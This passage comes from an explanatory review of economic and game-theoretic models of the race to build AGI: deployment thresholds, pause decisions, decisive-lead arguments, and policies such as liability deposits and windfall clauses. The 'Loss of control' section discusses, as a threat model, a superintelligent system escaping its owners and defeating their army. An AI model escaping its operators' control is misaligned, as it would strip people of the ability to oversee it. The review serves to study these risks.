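If nobody else could deploy, the player would compare deployment with a world without AGI, worth 0. It would then wait until V was greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is 37.5 when D is 100. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose. At a V of 30, for example, the first to deploy expects to lose 6 and the second expects to lose 20. If D rises to 1,000, the region stretches from 12.5 to 262.5. A worse catastrophe therefore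 widens the range of values at which players deploy at an expected loss, but doesn't restrain them.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as the other side doesn't either, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive striking first is. In the AGI race as he describes it, holding back protects nobody, because the other player deploys instead.

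The size of the catastrophe cancels out, but its probability still matters, because an unsafe AGI is less likely to deliver the prize. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.4, a player deploys only when V passes 25, twice the earlier threshold. Tan argues that a "warning shot," a serious but survivable AI disaster, would probably not slow the race, because it would only raise the players' estimate of D. But such a disaster might also convince players that their systems were less safe than they had thought, which would lower π and make them wait longer.

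### When the size of the catastrophe matters again

The loss cancels out because a player that waits faces the same danger as one that deploys. Tan drops this assumption by letting a player think its own AGI is safer than its rival's. If the player puts its own π at 0.8 and the rival's at 0.7, and D is 100, going first reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 10. That covers the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing. Tan calls this gain the saviour premium. It grows with D, so a player who fears catastrophe more has a stronger reason to deploy first. He names Amodei, Musk and Altman as leaders who have justified their companies' speed in this way.

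The same difference gives the less safe player a reason to hold back. If it agrees that its own π is 0.7 and the other player's is 0.8, it deploys only when V exceeds about 29, or about 157 if D is 1,000. When both players agree on who is safer, a worse catastrophe gives the less safe one more reason to hold back. If each believes it is the safer one, at least one is wrong, and both hurry to deploy.

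The size of the catastrophe also matters if both players might halt, because deploying could then create a danger that would otherwise never exist. With D at 100 and an even chance that the rival will hold back for good if the player does, the player's threshold doubles from 12.5 to 25. With D at 1,000, even a one-in-ten chance triples it to 37.5. Tan's result therefore holds only if the rival is certain to deploy. He says his model describes a race already under way, in which players expect their opponents to accelerate.

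The rival must also deploy just as early. Tan assumes that AGI becomes safer the longer developers spend on safety research. If a rival would take another year and raise π from 0.8 to 0.85, a player gains some safety by letting the rival go first. When D is 100, this raises the threshold from 12.5 to about 19.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. When this risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, they may race or show restraint, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, endless racing is not an equilibrium. Unlike Tan's players, who cannot protect themselves by waiting,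 a firm in this model can gain by pausing, because its rival also wants to avoid a disaster. The threat of a race later can also keep both firms at a safe pace now.

Suppose the firms' profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both advanced at full speed, but safety research can keep up with only half that speed. Staying at the safe pace then lowers their growth by 5 percentage points a year. If the disaster risk from racing is equivalent to a constant rate above 5 per cent a year, both are better off at the safe pace. Each might still be tempted to take a lead, so the shared benefit alone doesn't guarantee that they will slow down.

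Knowledge of a rival's progress is more useful in these models than in the 2013 model, whose teams choose once and cannot react. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its latest systems for a while, because it can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the early part of the race but not the end, when a player that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first.

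### What the models imply for policy

Sharing the prize reduces the gap between winning and losing. Suppose the winner in the two-team example must give the loser a quarter of the prize. Winning safely is then worth 0.75 and losing to a safe rival is worth 0.25, and the risk of disaster falls from 50 to 25 per cent. If the teams split the prize equally, the risk disappears. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the same model to a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute part of the profits from AGI.

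In Tan's example with D at 100, the first player would wait as long as is best for the two together only if the second received at least 40 per cent of the value of AGI. This share approaches half as D increases. Control is harder to divide in this way than money. A company could hand over 40 per cent of its profits and still decide how to use AGI, so a rival that feared domination would have almost as much reason to race as before.

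Tan also considers making whoever deploys first pay for the danger. He calculates that a liability of 2D would make that player wait until deployment benefited the two players combined. Since nobody could collect damages after extinction, he proposes that developers deposit the money in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. But the 2D figure assumes that a developer pays only if its AGI turns out to be unsafe. If deploying without a certificate always meant losing the deposit, the deposit could be smaller, 40 instead of 200 in the example. Tan admits that no developer could afford a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, though he thinks smaller deposits would still help. He also warns that a developer expecting total dominance might willingly give up the money. Even 2D leaves out losses to the rest of the world, because he counts only those of the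 two players.

The case for mergers is strong in most versions of the race. Armstrong and colleagues recommend them as the most useful way to reduce the number of teams, and in Gan's main scenario, going from three laboratories to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation improves welfare only in some circumstances. Mergers also leave fewer people in control of AGI, which neither Armstrong's group nor Tan treats as a harm to the public. Someone worried about one company dominating the world might accept a somewhat higher risk of catastrophe to keep a second company in the race.

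In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, limits on computing power would slow the arrival of AGI, but if there were few firms, the limits would also make AGI more dangerous when it arrived. A regulator would need to know whether the industry was above or below the critical market size, which depends on how likely catastrophe is. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress.

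She and her co-authors also see a case for a government project that puts safety ahead of speed, because it could offer a safer way to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. But if the project raced like everyone else, adding it to the two-team example as a third team would raise the risk from 50 to 67 per cent. A government that wanted AGI for military superiority might find it hard to run a cautious project.

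A company could also commit to slowing down on its own. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect rivals to slow down too if they believe the commitment. Gan is less optimistic. If one of three laboratories adopted the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50 to only 35 per cent. The risk would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Rivals might even speed up in response to a little restraint if the prize were small compared with what each laboratory would have without it.

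Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord does not limit speed. If it led every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the laboratories would put the rest into research, and the risk would fall only to 54 per cent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 per cent. Publishing every research finding immediately would slow the laboratories as much as the rule would, because none could get ahead. But in practice publication is delayed, and foreign rivals could use the findings too.

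### From the models to real developers

None of these papers measured how much a real developer dislikes a rival's victory, what it expects to gain from AGI or how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. The models show what players would do if the assumed values were right. Their predictions can also change completely with the assumptions. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that competition can make firms deploy too early, but also that firms may enter too late because they prefer to learn from their rivals' experiments. RAND says its own model, which treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, does not capture the full complexity of present-day racing.

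The fact that companies are racing does not show that they are in Tan's suicide region. He sees support for his model in the acceleration of American and Chinese AI in 2024 and 2025, when researchers were warning of extinction, but a developer that dismissed the warnings would also have accelerated. If that developer put π at 0.99 in his example with D at 100, the suicide region would shrink to between about 10 and 11. Above that range, the developer would expect to gain by deploying even with no rival.

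The models also treat each company or country as a single decision-maker that knows its own aims and calculates correctly, which does not describe OpenAI in 2017, when its founders were quarrelling. A developer might also race because it overestimates what winning would bring. Tan assumes that the second player gets almost nothing. If the second player would instead get a quarter of AGI's value, the first player would wait until V passed 25 rather than 12.5.

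## Would the first developer of AGI gain a decisive lead?

The race models mostly assign a prize to whoever finishes first, but a real developer would have to turn being first into power. Its AI would have to speed up the developer's research, and the faster research would have to widen its lead over the next developer. The developer or its government would then have to convert that lead into economic, cyber or military power before rivals could respond. If any of these steps failed, being first might still bring money and prestige, but not dominance.

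Bostrom's case for a decisive lead relies heavily on an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion." *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if research has to wait for people, chips or data.

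### What a four-month lead could become

Suppose a developer is four months of ordinary work ahead of its rival when it builds AI that makes research ten times as fast. If the rival continues at the ordinary pace, it needs four months to build the same AI, and by then the leader has made 40 months of ordinary progress. If the AI only doubles the speed of research, the leader makes 8 months of ordinary progress in that time.

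The rival may be speeding up too. If its slightly older systems already triple the speed of its research, it finishes the four months of work in about 40 days, and the leader makes only 13 months of progress in that time.

Once the rival has the same AI, it can also work ten times as fast. In the original example, it is still 40 months of ordinary progress behind, but it can cover that in four months. The leader's systems are far better at any given moment, but the rival will match each of them four months later. To gain a decisive lead, the leader therefore has to use its advantage within four months to do something the rival can't undo.

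A tenfold speed-up might also not last. If it halves every month as researchers use up the easy improvements, four months yield about 19 months of progress instead of 40. Some work can't go faster, such as experiments that have to run on a limited number of chips. If AI does four-fifths of the work ten times as fast and the remaining fifth takes as long as before, research goes only 3.6 times as fast overall, and four months yield about 14 months of progress. Even if AI did its four-fifths instantly, research would go only five times as fast.

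Chip factories are another limit. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses by a research group that tracks AI progress, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, it would grow about 21-fold in 40 months but only by about a third in four. A developer that did 40 months of research in four would have the resulting ideas without the extra chips that 40 months would normally bring. Better algorithms could make up for some of the missing chips, but Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has so far helped mostly in very large training runs.

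### How long leads last today

A developer would enter an intelligence explosion with whatever lead it already had. Epoch AI measures leads with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models took the top position between February 2024 and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

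These figures are for individual models, so they understate how long a company can stay ahead. OpenAI's o1 overtook o1-mini, also from OpenAI, in December 2024, and together the two kept the company in the lead for 194 days. Some changes at the top were also too small to be statistically meaningful. In September 2026 Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but Fable was ahead by three points in software engineering, so which model led depended on what was measured.

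The gap between countries is wider. According to Epoch AI, every top model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed models in the first five months of 2026, or six on a stricter comparison. The average was three months between 2023 and late 2025, so Epoch AI's figures don't show open models catching up. In cyber capabilities, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July that the best open model trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 for earlier ones. In October, Epoch AI put the gap at 6 to 7 months using a different measure.

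If research became ten times as fast, a company's seven-week lead would amount to 16 months of progress at the earlier pace, and a country's seven-month lead to almost six years. The country's lead is the more plausible basis for dominance, partly because it leaves more time to act.

Public scores could miss the most important lead, because companies don't always release their best models. A developer that expected an intelligence explosion would have good reason to keep its best system for its own research. Today's short leads are also weak evidence against Bostrom's argument, which predicts that leads will widen only once AI does much of the research. Because leads are short now, though, the widening would probably have to start from a small gap.

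### Is AI research feeding on itself yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if developers stopped adding researchers and chips. This "self-sustaining acceleration", as they call it, depends on how much algorithms improve when research effort increases, how much more capable those algorithms make AI, and how much the more capable AI adds to research effort. Each round of improvement speeds up the next if the product of these three responses is above one, and the acceleration fades if it is below one.

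The calculation uses a value of about 1 for the first response, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the second it uses 6.5, taken from the relation between computing power and ECI scores. With these values, the acceleration is self-sustaining if one extra point on the ECI raises research effort by at least 15 per cent (1 divided by 6.5).

Nobody has measured that effect directly, so the researchers make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, while 15 per cent a point would have required a gain of about nine times. The researchers think even fourfold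 is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

This conclusion depends heavily on the numbers used. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency covers only the first stage of training, and the paper also lists an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process. Using that figure, with the same growth in research inputs, lowers the threshold from 15 to about 7 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent would exceed it. But research inputs may have grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues stress how uncertain their estimate is and expect the feedback to get stronger.

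The laboratories' own measures also support this. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers in 64 per cent of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for its 2025 models. Its engineers merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, and in October Epoch AI found that its researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month. However, lines of code and computing bills measure how much the laboratories use AI, and research could speed up by much less than that use grows.

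A lead can widen without self-sustaining acceleration, since a developer that stays twice as fast as its rivals will keep pulling ahead. But if the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, a developer has to keep buying chips and hiring people to maintain its pace. That favours the developer with the most money, which may not be the one that built AGI first.

The acceleration could also be narrow. AI improves most easily at tasks where it can check its own answers, such as mathematics and making code run faster. Some of these gains are limited. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that already uses half of a chip's capacity, so its efficiency can at most double. A developer might greatly improve its algorithms this way without getting a system that could run a factory or plan a military campaign.

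### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a country could become dominant without attacking anyone. Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which then produce still more output. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones, so the gap between them would widen.

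Suppose an alliance produces 60 per cent of the world's output, and its output grows by 6 per cent a year while the rest of the world's grows by 4 per cent. If those rates stay constant, the alliance's share reaches 67 per cent after 15 years. If each side's growth rate instead rises in proportion to its output, the alliance's output increases tenfold in that time and the rest of the world's increases 2.5-fold. The alliance's share is then 86 per cent and would keep rising towards 100 per cent.

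The alliance has to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter. Forethought thinks AI could raise this to about 70 per cent if the United States gained as much as Britain did in the Industrial Revolution, and notes that the United States and its allies already produce more than half. Cutting off trade would be expensive at first, since no country makes everything it needs, but a country whose economy doubled every year could soon recover the loss.

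Forethought considers the spread of technology a more serious obstacle. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would make the most money by selling AI abroad, for example to German manufacturers. The new robots would then be in Germany, where German firms could use them to build more. To prevent this, the American government would have to block some of its own companies' most profitable sales. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks this would most likely happen through an alliance that extends today's chip controls against authoritarian countries.

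Resources in space might make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country with 90 per cent of world output might claim 90 per cent of the rest before others caught up. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho object that such forecasts often assume very capable AI without seriously analysing how hard the technology would be to build (summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

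A single company would have a much harder time. In Forethought's example, it first gets a monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings, while the world has about $400 trillion. If the monopoly lasts another nine months and the company's capital doubles every month, it ends up with $512 trillion. But Forethought had estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, and at that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion. According to a later note in the essay, faster doubling is more plausible if an intelligence explosion in software comes first. The company would also need its government not to intervene.

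### Copying and theft

Rivals can use what the leader has found without rediscovering it, either by training their own models on the answers of the leader's model, a method called distillation, or by stealing the model itself. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a five-level scale of security on which only the highest level would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. It states that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and that reaching level four or five would take far longer than a few months.

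In the four-month example, a rival that stole the leader's latest system would immediately have equally good AI, whether the leader had gained 8 months or 40. But it would still need chips to run the system. With a tenth as many chips as the leader, it could run only about a tenth as many copies, and its research would fall behind again. A lead in chips is therefore harder to steal than a lead in models, though not impossible. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia.

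Copying also takes time. In the forum discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argues that spying and leaks happen at an ordinary human pace, so a country deep in an intelligence explosion could advance faster than rivals could copy it. If a rival needs six months to copy a system and get it working, a leader improving at ten times the usual speed will by then have made 60 months of ordinary progress beyond that system. The commenter is sure that a head start of years would be enough to outgrow everyone else, but says only "maybe" of one measured in months, which is what companies and countries have now. AI could also help the leader secure its computers, or help the rival break into them.

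Rivals have tended to catch up with technological leaders by copying them. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay accompanying a RAND report on the same question, notes that Britain's monopoly in machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors both eroded. But it adds that a country can catch up in models without catching up economically. For example, a Chinese laboratory might match the best American system and still lack the data centres to offer it to a billion people.

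### From better AI to military power

Military dominance probably requires a very large lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI may improve in many small steps, with no single step large enough to let a country dominate a rival one step behind. A country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. In Aschenbrenner's example, the coalition that easily defeated Iraq in 1991 was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. To gain even 20 years in four months, a developer would have to make research 60 times as fast.

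The country would then have to build what its AI had designed. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whose work Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, studied earlier technologies with many uses and doubt that a country could quickly turn progress in AI into military dominance. Military strength depends largely on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones. Robotics has advanced more slowly than software, so a country with the world's best drone design could still need years to build enough drones. Robots that could build more robots would shorten that time, but someone would have to build the first ones in existing factories.

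Nuclear weapons make dominance harder still. A country that loses 99 per cent of its 300 warheads has three left, and the threat to destroy three cities may be enough to deter an attacker. The attacker would have to find or intercept practically all the warheads on its first attempt, using methods it could never fully rehearse against a real enemy. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do this. If he is wrong, a country decades behind in AI could still refuse the leading country's demands.

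Cyber power would come soonest because it needs no new factories. A leader could use it to sabotage a rival's data centres, which may be the most realistic way to turn a lead of months into one of years. AISI reported that two closed models released in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. But open models have been reaching similar levels within months, and defenders can use AI to find and repair the same weaknesses. Epoch AI and Ipsos polls in June and September found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had suffered a cyber incident, though such polls would not detect one government secretly breaking into another's laboratories.

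### Would the first company keep the profits?

A company could build the best AI and earn little from it, because what it can charge depends on the next-best system. Suppose its AI would add $100 million a year to a factory's profits and costs $10 million a year to run. With no competitors, it could charge almost $100 million. But if a rival's system adds $90 million at the same running cost, competition pushes the rival's price down towards $10 million, and the leader can charge only about $20 million. The factory keeps the remaining $80 million.

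Similarly, Forethought thinks that if several American companies have AGI, the German manufacturers that supply the machines and workers might keep most of the gains. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, argues that if the best model's lead has shrunk as much as the index indicates, building models is no longer a winner-take-all business. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that users gain considerably more from chatbots than the companies earn from them.

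Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* starts from the opposite premise, that the leading American developers keep most of the gains. It argues that countries without their own advanced AI might then permanently lose their economic and political influence. The premise would hold only if the leading companies avoided undercutting one another and cheap open models stayed too far behind to be useful substitutes.

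Profit and dominance can also require opposite choices. A company that sells its best AI earns money to buy chips, but it also lets rivals train on its answers and lets customers build new industries elsewhere. If it keeps the system to itself, it protects its lead but gives up the revenue. A government can use taxes to fund a system it keeps secret, which is another reason a decisive lead is more plausible for a state than for a company. A state could become militarily superior while competition wiped out its AI companies' profits.

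### How a mistaken belief can drive a race

The hope of a decisive lead can cause a race even if such a lead is impossible, because developers and governments act on what they expect a lead to bring. In the earlier example, a builder sure of winning accepted up to a 64 per cent risk of catastrophe when it valued the rival's victory at 0.4, but only 28 per cent when it valued that victory at 0.8. A builder might therefore accept an extra 36 percentage points of risk if it wrongly expects the winner to dominate the loser, when the loser would stay independent and catch up later.

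Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a payoff table to show how two countries can make this mistake together. Each gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do, and a country that holds back while the other races gets 0. Racing alone is worth 4 if it is very likely to bring a decisive lead, and 3 if such a lead is less likely. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes. If both countries believe racing alone is worth 4, each expects to do better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3.

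Correcting the belief in a decisive lead may not be enough to prevent a race. If racing alone is worth 3, a country does equally well by racing or holding back when the other holds back, but racing keeps it from getting 0 if the other races. If racing alone is worth only 2.5, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will race is below one in three. A government that has stopped believing in a decisive lead might still race because it suspects that its rival believes in one.

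In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that countries were not yet racing to AGI, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved freely between countries. They warned that if one country began to race, others could become convinced that they had to race too. Official language may also convince them. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks whether AI could cause a second "Great Divergence," like the one in which industrial nations pulled away from the rest, and describes how the administration is preparing for American dominance. It also calls the future impact of AI uncertain, but that is unlikely to reassure a rival government planning for the worst.

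The belief is also hard to disprove in advance. Someone who expects leads to widen only after AI takes over the research won't change their mind because of seven-week leads. The only conclusive test would be for somebody to build AGI and try to use it.

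## Would winning the race serve the winner?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts that the first country with superintelligence could dominate all the others, but argues that countries still shouldn't race to be first, because the power that makes superintelligence attractive also makes it dangerous to pursue. A country that wanted to win would have to escape attack while it was building superintelligence, keep control of what it built, and then stop so much power from destroying its own system of government.

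Katzke and Futerman borrow two assumptions from people who favour racing. The first is that superintelligence would bring a military advantage decisive enough to cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments understand this and act mainly to survive, not to expand. Without defending either assumption, they try to show that anyone who believes both should prefer a halt.

The dangers come one after another, so the overall risk is greater than the risk from any one of them. Katzke and Futerman give no probabilities, but if a country had, for illustration, an 80 per cent chance of getting past each danger, it would have about a 51 per cent chance of getting past all three. Even then, its rival might finish first.

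### Preventive attack

If superintelligence would let its builder disarm a nuclear power, that country would have to act before the project succeeded or be at the builder's mercy. Katzke and Futerman expect that the country would consider using cyberattacks, conventional strikes or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, and would hope to keep the war limited.

They consider three ways the builder might avoid this and find that none works. A rival that didn't realise what was at stake wouldn't be racing, so there would be no need to beat it. A project this large would use too much electricity and too many chips and people to stay secret. If the rival thought it could still win, the race would be close and the builder would have no lead to use for safety work. Good security doesn't solve the problem either. It stops a rival from keeping up by stealing the builder's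 work, but that gives the rival more reason to attack.

Whether a rival would attack depends on what it expects to happen if it waits. Suppose it values the status quo at 0.9, life under the winner at 0.4 and nuclear war at 0, and is sure a strike would stop the project. If it is also sure the project would otherwise succeed, it should strike if the risk of nuclear war is below 56 per cent. If it thinks the project has only an even chance of success, the limit falls to 28 per cent. If it is sure the project would succeed but values life under the winner at 0.8, the limit is 11 per cent. An attack is therefore most likely from a government that dreads losing and is confident that it will lose, and few governments would be that confident until late in the race.

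Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI in which the countries that fell behind regularly went to war, but players in a game don't risk their own cities. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, then let China test a bomb in 1964, which is some evidence that a country needn't go to war to stop a rival. But the United States had less to fear from the first Chinese bombs, which couldn't disarm it, than China would have from the superintelligence that Katzke and Futerman assume, which could disarm China.

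Nuclear danger could also rise before anyone has superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI may make it easier to locate submarines and missiles. A country that merely suspects its enemy of having this ability might put its own weapons on higher alert. Faster military decisions would leave leaders less time to call each other.

### Loss of control

Katzke and Futerman argue that if AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage, a loss of control would be both more harmful and more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is overall. A system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's army. To gain such an advantage over rivals with good AI of their own, the system would have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to check that methods of control still worked. Racing would shorten that time further.

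The claim about harm is almost true by definition if the system does the fighting itself. It is weaker if AI only designs a missile shield that officers operate, because they could lose control of the AI and still control the shield. The claim about likelihood is only comparative. If rapid progress triples the risk, someone who put it at 1 per cent will raise their estimate to 3 per cent, and fear of a rival can justify accepting a much higher risk than that.

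In one of Katzke and Futerman's own examples, the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence if it built one. It thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and it considers either a Chinese victory or a Chinese loss of control as bad as extinction. A government concerned only with its own survival will then build. Restraint would be the better choice only if it brought the chance that China builds below 10 per cent.

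### Power within the winning country

The last danger arises only if the project succeeds. A company, a project director or a few security officials would then control a system that could defeat any army, including their own country's. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely to succeed. They want superintelligence to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, just as soldiers can refuse unlawful orders. Working out how to do this would take lawyers and political philosophers as well as engineers. A rushed project would have little time to consult them, and its secrecy would exclude the public as well as spies.

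Military advantage abroad doesn't always bring power at home. American presidents have commanded enough nuclear weapons to destroy any country, but that arsenal hasn't let them overrule Congress or the courts, because nuclear weapons are no use for policing a city. An AI system that could run surveillance, policing and government offices would be much more useful to a would-be dictator.

This danger also affects people differently. American voters would lose by it, but the official or founder who ended up in charge would gain, and for someone who wants control, that is a reason to win. China's leaders have no liberal democracy to lose, though they might fear that whoever ran the project would replace them. Katzke and Futerman treat each country as a single actor trying to preserve itself, but if the people making the decision expect to hold the power afterwards, winning could serve them even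 if it ruined their country.

### How the payoffs change

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would do better by racing whatever the other did, so both would race even though they would prefer that both stop.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change the payoffs in steps to get from the first to the second. As before, the numbers only rank the outcomes. The table gives one country's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

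| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than advocates think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Lowering the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 makes the outcome worse but leaves the prisoner's dilemma intact, because 4 is still more than 3 and 1 is still more than 0. Lowering the value of racing alone to 3 may not prevent a race either, as the earlier example showed. Only the last step produces a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify that step by arguing that cooperation, possibly with some deterrence, would reduce the dangers of AI and could lower the risk of war. Someone who expects little from cooperation would accept the changes only through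 the third row.

The second row lowers the value of mutual racing because of the dangers but keeps the value of racing alone at 4, although a country racing alone could also lose control of its AI or provoke an attack. If these dangers lowered the value of racing alone to 2, the second row would already be a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman use similar values: 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone.

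Racing is still the best reply to a racing rival in every row. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say that a country should race against a rival that is certain to race, because human extinction may be much worse than a rival's domination, and their numbers don't reflect that possibility. If mutual racing were worth −1, holding back would be better even against a racing rival. They also think such certainty is unrealistic, because one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race.

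The payoffs also determine how much trust a halt requires. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine. With the payoffs in the last row of the table, that chance must be greater than one in three. If Katzke and Futerman had valued mutual restraint at 2.5 instead of 10, it would have to be greater than two in three. Their claim that a halt could last with fairly weak trust therefore depends on mutual restraint being far better than racing alone, and nobody has measured the difference.

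### When a leader or a laggard would pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model the choice in more detail. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed, and it comes from the same side of the debate. Its authors include Dung and Aguirre, who is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute. In 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

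In the model, a leader and a laggard each choose once whether to race or to pause. A racer that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses removes this risk from its own project but is less likely to win. The choice depends on four variables:

- The capability gap between the countries sets each one's chance of winning when both make the same choice.
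- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of catastrophe, C, uses a scale on which a safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both countries.
- Technological uncertainty, σ (sigma), is the part that chance plays in who wins. When it is low, a country gains more by cutting corners.

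Let r be the risk from racing, L a country's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and B the value of r/σ. A country pauses in response to a pausing rival if

C > W × L × (1 − e^(−B)) / r − 1

and in response to a racing rival if

C > W × L × (1 − r) × (e^B − 1) / r − 1

The same formulas apply to the leader and the laggard, but the laggard has a higher L and so needs a higher C before it will pause. The table gives the lowest C at which a country pauses when W is 1 and σ is 0.1.

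| Chance of winning if both make the same choice | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (clear leader) | at any C | 0.97 |
| 50% (level) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 10% (clear laggard) | 3.7 | 16.8 |

If the countries are level, both race when C is below 1.6 and both pause when it is above 8.9. Between those values, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same.

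When one side has a clear lead, the leader pauses and the laggard races for some values of C. If C is 2, a leader that pauses still has a 67 per cent chance of beating a racing laggard. It expects a payoff of 0.57, compared with 0.47 if it raced too. The laggard expects 0.18 from racing and 0.10 from pausing. Both pause once C is above 3.7, because the laggard then has too little chance of winning to justify the danger.

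A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If the prize, W, falls to 0.7, the thresholds for level countries drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty also makes pausing easier. With W at 1 and the uncertainty, σ, at 0.2, the thresholds are 0.8 and 2.2.

When W is 1, a country that thinks defeat is as bad as extinction has a C of 0, so it chooses to race an equal rival. Katzke and Futerman's government, which cares only about its own survival, would be in this position. In the model, evenly matched countries consider pausing only if extinction is worse than defeat by more than 1.6 times the difference between winning and losing. Katzke and Futerman can still favour restraint because they also count the danger of war and the threat to the winner's institutions, which the model leaves out.

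The model also makes a pause more attractive than a real one might be. In the model, someone still builds superintelligence eventually, and it is certain to be safe if both countries pause. A real moratorium might only reduce the danger, or end with the problem unsolved. The countries also choose only once, so the model can't show whether they would detect cheating or how they would respond.

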